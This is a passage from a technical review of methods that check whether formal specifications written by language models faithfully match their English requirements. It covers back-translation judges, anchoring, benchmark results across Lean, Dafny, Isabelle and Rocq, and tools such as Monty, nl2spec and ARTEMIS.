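| Altered, unfaithful | 182 | 665 | 310 | 223 |
| Total | 362 | 1,296 | 920 | 656 |

The rewritten pairs are controls for judges that merely notice edits. A Dafny control might join two postconditions with "and", for example. In the other three languages, the rewrites follow five rules:

| Rule | Example |
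|---|---|
| Add a true condition | P becomes "true ∧ P" |
| Add a false alternative | P becomes "P ∨ false" |
| Negate twice | P becomes ¬¬P |
| Replace "for all" | ∀x P(x) becomes ¬∃x ¬P(x) |
| Swap an equivalence | P ↔ Q becomes Q ↔ P |

A control is useful only if its meaning is unchanged, and the evidence for this varies by language. For Dafny, the verifier had to prove each new contract equivalent to the original under its preconditions. It also had to fail to prove the postcondition false, because contradictory contracts could be trivially equivalent. For Lean, a fixed set of proof tactics had to prove each new statement equivalent to the old one. Amster and colleagues dropped any candidate that did not pass these checks.

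For Isabelle and Rocq, they argued in general that each rule is valid for every statement, but didn't check individual rewrites. If the rewriting program misapplied a rule, the incorrect rewrite would stay in the benchmark, labelled "faithful". Rocq's basic logic also needs an extra axiom to make P and ¬¬P equivalent, although ordinary mathematics treats them as the same.

The unfaithful theorem statements come from edits that negate the whole statement or turn "for all" into "there exists". Some Lean edits instead change a number or swap < and ≤. In Dafny, the edits change either the contract or the requirement.

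Some of the Dafny labels are debatable because they mark a contract as unfaithful when it is only stronger than the requirement. For example, one altered requirement is "Assign the second integer to the first integer", while the contract specifies a swap of the two integers. A swap includes that assignment, so the contract still meets the requirement. The textbook audit in the previous section accepted stronger theorems of this kind. The plain direct judge failed to flag a quarter of the pairs with altered requirements, and some of those misses may be reasonable.

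Amster and colleagues also fixed a leak in an earlier version of the experiment. claimcheck's prompts, but not the direct judge's, included row names such as `putnam_1962_a1__control__true_and`, which revealed how the program had made the row. They removed the names and discarded the old results.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed defects

The plain direct judge was Sonnet with the requirement and the formal text, answering only yes or no. A better-informed version also received claimcheck's lists of harmless rewrites and kinds of mismatch. These are the macro recalls, in percent:

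| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the lists | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain judge and 4.2 to 6.0 over the judge with the lists. The smaller gains are the fairer measure, because the lists alone account for 3.4 to 4.9 points. In every language, claimcheck corrected more of the informed judge's errors than it introduced, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

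Most of the gain came from faithful pairs. The informed direct judge accepted 66.5% to 85.6% of these, depending on the language, and claimcheck accepted 77.8% to 91.7%. Acceptance of the untouched originals also rose, from 69.7–91.9% to 78.4–95.2%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the artificial rewrites.

On Lean, claimcheck caught fewer defects. The share of unfaithful statements it rejected was 88.4%, down from 95.9% for the informed direct judge. In numbers of statements, this comes to roughly:

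| Lean statements | Direct judge with the lists | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful but rejected, of 631 | 186 | 80 |
| Unfaithful but accepted, of 665 | 27 | 77 |

Claimcheck raised about 106 fewer false alarms than the informed judge but accepted about 50 more wrong statements. This raises macro recall, but someone who worries more about wrong specifications than wasted reviews might not consider it an improvement. If half of all Lean statements were faithful, about 95% of those the informed judge accepted would be faithful, compared with 88% for claimcheck. If only a tenth were faithful, the shares would be 66% and 46%.

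Outside Lean, the share of defects caught rose slightly on Dafny and fell by at most 3.3 points on Isabelle and Rocq. Half of Lean's unfaithful statements have changed numbers or swapped inequalities, and no other language has these edits. The difference between < and ≤ is easy to blur in English, so the edits may explain Lean's larger drop, though the paper doesn't break the misses down by type.

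The labels may also make the reduction in false alarms look larger than it is. Amster and colleagues assume that every original PutnamBench statement is faithful. If some aren't, a direct judge is marked wrong for noticing an error in the Lean, while claimcheck can be marked right because its back-translation left the error out. The hundreds of corrections to miniF2F show that published formal statements can contain many such errors.

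### Anchoring by a visible requirement

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards other information shown alongside the thing being judged. Amster and colleagues cite experiments in which model judges favoured answers because of their position, or changed a grade after seeing an uninformative earlier score. They expect a visible requirement to have the same effect.

To test this, Amster and colleagues gave the translator the requirement and left the rest of claimcheck unchanged. The share of defects caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points across the four languages, while the share of faithful pairs accepted stayed the same or rose. Anchoring would produce this result, because a translator that has the requirement tends to repeat it, and the judge then compares the requirement with a near copy. Macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, because accepting more faithful pairs partly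 made up for the missed defects.

The direct judge's mistakes are harder to explain by anchoring. On Lean, the informed direct judge missed only 4% of the defects and rejected about 30% of the faithful statements. If seeing the requirement had made Sonnet agree too readily, it should have missed many of the defects.

Seeing the formal text seems to be the larger cause of this judge's errors. Giving the informed judge a back-translation as well, in claimcheck's format, raised macro recall by only 0.5 to 2.8 points. Removing the formal text then raised it by another 1.4 to 4.5 points. When the judge could see the formal text, its acceptance rate for faithful theorem statements was 9.9 to 12.0 points lower. Odd but harmless notation probably leads it to reject them, and a plain English description leaves that notation out. So hiding the requirement from the translator helps catch defects, and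 hiding the formal text from the judge mainly prevents false alarms.

Other ablations rule out some simpler explanations. Amster and colleagues removed several entries from the lists that could have revealed answers because they described rewrites used to produce the controls. Macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points. They also had the judge compare the requirement directly with the formal text, using claimcheck's own answer format. This scored 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than the version with both the formal text and a back-translation. It also did worse than the informed judge that answered only yes or no, so claimcheck's longer answer format doesn't explain its success.

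A single prompt could also ask a model to translate first and then compare, while telling it not to let the requirement influence the translation. Socket, a site that republishes software documentation, has results from an early claimcheck test that compared this approach with separate calls. The test used 36 pairs of requirements and Dafny lemmas, eight of them deliberately wrong. Separate calls gave 104 correct verdicts out of 108 over three runs, while the single prompt gave 31 out of 36 in one run. This suggests that withholding the requirement works better than telling a model to ignore it while translating. But the test set is tiny, the prompts differed in other ways, and accepting every pair would have been right 28 times out of 36.

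### A better judge gains almost nothing

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges. Haiku still wrote the back-translations, and every judge also saw the formal text, which had been the weaker version of claimcheck with Sonnet. These are the macro recalls for two of the languages:

| Judge | Lean: plain | Lean: lists | Lean: claimcheck | Dafny: plain | Dafny: lists | Dafny: claimcheck |
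|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

On Lean, DeepSeek alone did little better than the 50% it would get by giving every pair the same answer, and the back-translation added 27 points. Gemini scored within a point of its informed direct judge in all four languages, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Using Gemini as the translator too changed its scores by at most 1.1 points.

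Changing the judge can help more than adding a back-translation. Gemini, given only the requirement and the formal text, beat Sonnet with the full blind version of claimcheck on Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. It lost only on Dafny, by 91.4 to 93.1, and it needed one call instead of two.

The back-translation may partly replace reasoning that the direct judge couldn't do. The plain prompt allowed only a yes or no, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off because that mode didn't work with the required answer format. Writing out what a formula means makes it easier to judge, so a judge that can't write it out benefits when another model does. A test with reasoning switched on would show how much of DeepSeek's 27-point gain remains.

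The table doesn't show whether strong judges would benefit from the fully blind version, because the judges in this test always had the formal text. Sonnet did better without it. Gemini has less to gain, since it already gets about 95% right when it sees the text, and without the text it might miss details that Haiku leaves out.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of metric explains much of the gap in Mathesis, but not why claimcheck did better. F1 calculated from the Lean results is about 0.88 for claimcheck and 0.81 for the informed direct judge, so claimcheck would lead by either measure.

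Missed errors do not explain why the round trip lost in Mathesis, because it rejected about 41 of the 43 unfaithful statements. The errors in Mathesis came from a real translator, while Amster and colleagues planted theirs, as does *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) in DriftBench, a set of altered Lean statements. A real mistake can be very hard to see in English. In one of the Mathesis paper's examples, Sₙ should be the sum a₁ + … + aₙ, but the Lean sums a₀ through aₙ₋₁. Either could be translated back as "the sum of the first n terms".

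It lost on the faithful statements, which differed greatly between the experiments. PutnamBench's originals are mostly compact, and the controls differ from them in small ways that claimcheck's lists describe. Gaokao problems can be long and can define their own terms. In one, some numbers "can be evenly divided into m groups", each forming an arithmetic sequence. The expert-written Lean expresses this with a function that assigns a group number to each position, a condition that every group has four members, and an ordering of each group with constant steps. A literal back-translation would describe all three parts, and the judge would have to work out that together they mean the same as one short phrase. A direct judge faces the same difficulty, but it can start from the phrase and look for the matching parts of the formula.

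The judge's instructions probably made this worse. Yu and colleagues took their round trip from Lean Workbook, whose judge must treat two problems as different if any statement in them differs. The Mathesis paper prints the prompt for the direct judge but not the one for the round trip. If the round-trip prompt kept that instruction, many faithful but clumsy back-translations would have failed, and requiring four agreements would have made even more fail. Amster and colleagues removed a similar instruction to be strict and told the judge which differences to ignore.

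The direct judges weren't comparable either. The judge in Mathesis reasoned through four criteria and still accepted nearly half of the unfaithful statements, while the judge in claimcheck gave only a verdict and rejected too many faithful ones. A method would therefore help in Mathesis if it made verdicts stricter, but in claimcheck if it made them more lenient.

Weak judges alone can't explain the result in Mathesis, because the weakest judges in claimcheck gained the most. A weak translator might explain it, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote the back-translations in Mathesis, while Haiku or a stronger model wrote them for every judge in the claimcheck comparison. Running claimcheck on the 98 gaokao statements twice, with DeepSeek-V3 and then Haiku as the translator, would separate the effect of the translator from that of the prompts.

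### What the claimcheck benchmark leaves out

Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be too easy to show differences between good systems. Negating the whole statement accounts for 92% of the unfaithful pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and negation is among the easiest defects to catch. About 45% of the faithful pairs in those two languages come from three trivial rewrites (adding "true", adding "false" and negating twice). These test whether a judge can ignore clutter more than they test whether it can read a specification.

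Amster and colleagues also note that nobody proved that changing a number or an inequality always changes the meaning, so a few statements labelled unfaithful may be equivalent to the originals. Every item is a single contract or theorem, short enough to read alongside its requirement, so the results don't cover long developments whose meaning depends on many definitions.

The benchmark also omits the 60 CloverBench pairs in which the docstring and the contract share a gap. The two texts often still agree, but not reliably enough for Amster and colleagues to label the pairs by rule. They left hand-labelling for later.

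## Making two translations less likely to share a mistake

claimcheck hides the requirement from the back-translator, so the model can't simply repeat it. But two translators can still make the same mistake without copying, because both misread a phrase or both assume the usual case. The value of a second translation depends on how often that happens.

Suppose two translators each get 10% of requirements wrong, and a solver compares their formulas. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of requirements. Now suppose that half of each translator's errors are in common, so that both write the same wrong formula for the same requirement, and that their other errors never coincide. Both are then wrong on 5%:

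| | Independent errors | Half the errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |

If the two translators' errors are independent, comparing their formulas catches at least 90% of the first translator's mistakes, and probably more, since two wrong formulas will often differ. If half the errors are shared, the comparison catches 50%. Among the pairs that agree, at most 1.2% are wrong when errors are independent and 5.6% when half are shared.

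The translators that share errors also agree more often, on 90% of requirements compared with at most 82% for translators whose errors are independent. A rise in agreement may therefore mean only that the translators have become more alike. Adding a third translator with the same weakness would not expose the errors in the 5% of requirements that both already get wrong in the same way.

### Formalizing the same text more than once

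In redundant formalization, which Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use, every formula starts from the original text instead of from a description of another formula.

The test has to compare the formulas themselves. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that formulas can differ in meaning even when a solver gives the same verdict on each. For example, a solver reports both "age > 18" and "age < 18" as satisfiable because each holds for some age. An equivalence test would find that they differ at age 20.

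The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking meaning an open challenge and lists voting among several formalizations as one current approach. Voting can favour a common mistake, so one alternative is to use a second translator that isn't a language model, such as the grammar in Clark and Katz's FOL-Proof. FOL-Proof returns "NotDerivable", which is evidence of a mistake, if it has tried every supported reading without finding a match, and "Abstain" if the check was inconclusive.

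### Accepting every right answer and a wrong one

Dai and colleagues keep a language model as the translator but have it write in two different formal languages. They define what counts as a correct result with the sets introduced earlier, where ⟦ψ⟧ contains the input–output pairs that a specification admits and ⟦η⟧ those that the user intends:

- A specification is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so it admits nothing unintended.
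- It is complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so it admits everything intended.
- It is correct if it is both.

Their example is the earlier HumanEval task of finding the last index at which an array's values drop, or −1 if they never do. Let D(i) mean that the array a drops at index i:

D(i): 1 ≤ i < |a| ∧ a[i] < a[i − 1]

In logic, the faulty version that always allows −1 is:

r = −1 ∨ (D(r) ∧ ∀i (D(i) → i ≤ r))

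This specification accepts every right answer, so it is complete, but it isn't sound. Without "r = −1 ∨", it would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject −1 for [1, 2, 3], where −1 is right. A correct specification allows −1 only when no index satisfies D.

The difference matters when someone uses the specification to check code. A program whose loop stops just before index 1 returns −1 instead of 1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the unsound specification would accept that answer.

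### Two languages for one task

The model first writes ten specifications in ordinary first-order logic. An algorithm cuts them into fragments and turns each fragment into a named building block. The blocks form a small language made for that one task. The algorithm builds two such languages by cutting the specifications in different places.

Let L stand for the part of the formula that makes r the largest such index. Two languages could then express the faulty specification like this, in a simplified version of an example from the paper:

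```
Language 1:  MinusOneOr(DropAnd(L))
Language 2:  MinusOneOr(And(D, L))
```

Here `DropAnd(x)` means "D(r) and x". The first version is a chain of three blocks and the second has four blocks and a branch, so renaming blocks can't turn one into the other.

Dai and colleagues call two languages contrapuntal, after musical counterpoint, if both can express the intended specification and no correct formula in one can be turned into a correct formula in the other by renaming its blocks one-to-one.

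Only the user knows the intended specification, so the algorithm applies these conditions to the ten starting specifications instead. Both languages must be able to express each one, but never with the same shape. If Language 2 also contained `DropAnd`, it could build the same three-block chain, and the algorithm would reject the pair.

The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The method replaces the blocks with their definitions to turn the specifications back into ordinary logic. It accepts a specification if the solver Z3 proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

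### How much the errors separate

To measure shared errors, Dai and colleagues took pairs of wrong specifications and counted how many were equivalent. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, 25.23% of pairs were equivalent when the model wrote both in ordinary logic, compared with 21.88% when it used the two special languages. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. These are averages over GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, with Qwen3.6-Flash run both with and without its thinking mode.

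The reduction on HumanEval+ is small. Switching to a new language can keep the model from repeating mistakes it makes while writing a formula, but the model may misunderstand the English before it starts writing, and that misunderstanding can appear in both translations. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as Dai and colleagues note, citing *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by Kim and colleagues.

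The next table compares the method with the round trip from the Texas experiment and with voting, and averages the three model settings. "Correct" means that a specification accepted every reference output and caught every faulty program in the tests:

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an acceptance | HumanEval+: correct acceptances | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an acceptance | LiveCodeBench: correct acceptances |
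|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 64.6% | 37% | 52.0% | 18% |
| Voting | 73.3% | 33% | 48.8% | 20% |
| Two languages | 29.8% | 51% | 8.8% | 47% |

Acceptances are much more reliable with two languages than with the round trip, but there are far fewer of them. If a user picked one accepted specification at random for each LiveCodeBench task, using two languages would give a correct specification for roughly 4% of all tasks and a wrong one for 5%. The round trip would give a correct one for about 10% and a wrong one for about 42%. Some of the improvement in reliability may come from accepting specifications mainly for easier tasks.

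About half of the specifications the method accepts are still wrong, partly because a specification needs to match only one of the ten in the other language. Suppose a particular mistake appears independently in 10% of the specifications in each language. It will appear at least once in both sets of ten about 42% of the time, and the method will then accept it.

Dai and colleagues examined 216 failures, of which 84 were wrong acceptances and 132 were wrong rejections. If each failure is one task under one model setting, which fits their other figures, the method was wrong about 44% of the time when it accepted anything, and it rejected everything about half the time when the model had initially produced a correct specification.

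In most of the wrong acceptances, none of the starting specifications was correct, so the languages were based entirely on incorrect ones. The wrong rejections had more varied causes. In 45 cases the model wrote no valid specification in at least one language, and in 19 the algorithm found no suitable pair of languages. In the other 68 no specifications matched, and in 38 of those Z3 couldn't decide whether some pair was equivalent.

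Making the languages different isn't enough by itself. When Dai and colleagues split the starting specifications at random and built one language from each half, without the conditions on shape and expressiveness, the average share of correct acceptances per task fell by about a third. The full method uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the round trip.

### Clauses, code and tests

Combining checks that fail for different reasons can also reduce shared errors. Monty, the Java assertion tool from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, both compares texts and runs the program. Its assertions are written in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which adds formal contracts to Java code.

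For each English assertion, Monty has a model write five JML candidates. A separate call describes each candidate in English. Another call compares the description with the original assertion, clause by clause in both directions, and gives a score from −1 (complete contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). Monty averages eight scores and drops candidates whose average is below 0.6.

The judge also receives the method's name, parameters, return value and documentation. This helps with an assertion that begins "If the index is valid", for a method that inserts an element into a list. One candidate's description requires the index to be less than the list's old size. But in a list of three items, index 3 is also valid, because inserting there adds an item to the end. A judge has to know what the method does to notice that the candidate leaves out this case. The candidate scored 0.525, so Monty dropped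 it.

Testing alone would miss an assertion whose only fault was leaving out a case, because a correct program would still satisfy it. The clause check missed the candidate that crashes when the inserted element is null, but randomly generated tests exposed the crash.

Because programmers also write assertions to find bugs, the English assertion may be false of the code. Monty therefore keeps both the highest-scoring candidate that passes the tests and the highest-scoring one that fails them. If both reach the threshold, it prompts the programmer with a question about an input on which the two candidates differ.

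On the main set of 416 tasks, 85.3% of GPT-oss's first answers were correct, compared with 92.8% of the answers that Monty returned. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 75.0% and 91.6%. Most of Qwen's gain came from Monty returning no answer for 72 tasks, since the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315. On a subset of 96 tasks, Monty raised the number of correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8 from 87 to 88.

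The English in the main set may have made the comparison easier, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it by describing the correct assertions, and another model is likely to describe a correct candidate in similar words. One of the paper's authors therefore wrote the English for 39 more tasks. On these, the share of correct answers rose from 74.4% to 86.8% for GPT-oss and from 64.1% to 85.2% for Qwen, although Qwen's number of correct answers fell from 25 to 23.

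The paper also compares the clause check with simpler ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Check | Judge gets code context? | All tasks | Hand-written English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | Yes | 0.622 | 0.559 |
| Round trip, one overall question | No | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Round trip, entailment both ways | No | 0.608 | 0.737 |
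| Round trip, clause by clause | No | 0.618 | 0.636 |
| Round trip, clause by clause | Yes | 0.659 | 0.664 |

Comparing clauses helped little without the code context. Even with it, the clause check was only moderately good at ranking candidates, and entailment did better on the hand-written English. On 20 tasks with deliberately faulty code, adding the context lowered the clause check's score from 0.600 to 0.510, though that is a very small set. The tests probably account for much of Monty's improvement, but the paper doesn't report the full system's results without the clause check.

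The context could also cause shared errors. The model reads the same documentation when it writes, describes and judges an assertion, so a misleading comment could affect all three steps. The model may also see the original assertion during the describing step. The prompt for that step includes the class's code, which contains the original assertion as a comment in the writing step, and the paper doesn't mention removing that comment.

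### Returning the question to the author

Adding translators can't settle what an ambiguous requirement means, because they may all choose a reading that the author didn't intend. They may also all make the same assumption about something the requirement leaves out.

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, give the example "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." They translate such sentences into linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The expert who wrote the sentence meant the first of these formulas, but the model wrote the second:

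G(a → (b ∨ X b))

G(a → X X b)

The first formula requires b at the same step as a or one step later, and the second requires b exactly two steps later. If a holds only at step 0 and b only at step 1, the first is true and the second is false.

The nl2spec tool displays each phrase beside the piece of formula that the model wrote for it. For example, the user can correct `X X b` to `b | X b`, and the model then translates the whole sentence again using the correction. The tool also displays a confidence score, but the score comes from voting among the model's own answers, so a misreading that the model repeats will get a high score.

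Five experts wrote 36 difficult sentences for the evaluation, at least nine of them ambiguous. OpenAI's Codex model translated 16 as intended on the first attempt, and up to three rounds of corrections per sentence raised this to 31. However, the researchers seem to have made the corrections themselves, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice a wrong fragment. The user also has to be able to read temporal logic.

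Some ambiguities don't need to be resolved. Another example from Cosler and colleagues is "a holds until b holds or always a holds". The words "or always a holds" can belong to the "until" condition or form a separate alternative, but the formulas for both readings allow the same behaviour. A solver could check this, so the user wouldn't need to be asked which reading they meant.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) ask the user only about differences in behaviour. Their tool, ARTEMIS, presents short traces, which are step-by-step examples of what a system might do, and the user accepts or rejects each one without having to read a formula.

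One requirement is for an aircraft to "latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The phrase doesn't specify when the pullup must begin or how long it must last. ARTEMIS first has a model divide the requirement into parts and propose several versions of each part in a restricted form of English with fixed meanings. The user checks that the division hasn't lost or added anything. ARTEMIS then produces traces for one part at a time, where possible using only the variables that matter to that part.

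Suppose the pullup is off at the first step of a trace, on at the second and off from then on. "Immediately" rules this trace out, while "at the next point" and "eventually" allow it, so the user's answer eliminates at least one version. ARTEMIS looks for traces that about half of the remaining versions allow. In the paper's example, three answers reduce nine versions to one, whereas comparing the versions in pairs could take eight answers.

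Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier systems on five sets of safety-critical requirements. For requirements with more than ten candidates, they report that manual effort fell by a factor of 2.52 on average. But the search can find the intended meaning only if the model generated it as a candidate. The example ends with "at next point pullup", which requires the pullup at one step but doesn't require it to stay on. An engineer who takes "latch" to mean that it must stay on would need a candidate that requires this.

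Omissions are harder to turn into questions. nl2spec has no phrase to display for a missing condition, although the user can add one. ARTEMIS shows traces that contain only variables from the candidates. If the author forgot to mention the aircraft's altitude and the model didn't add it, no trace will include altitude, and the user will have to remember it without help.

The coding tool Kiro looks for gaps and contradictions in requirements, as well as ambiguities. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, models translate the requirements into logic, solvers find the problems, and the user gets a question with two possible answers. The user can let a language model choose instead, which saves time, but that model may favour the same reading as the model that wrote the formula.
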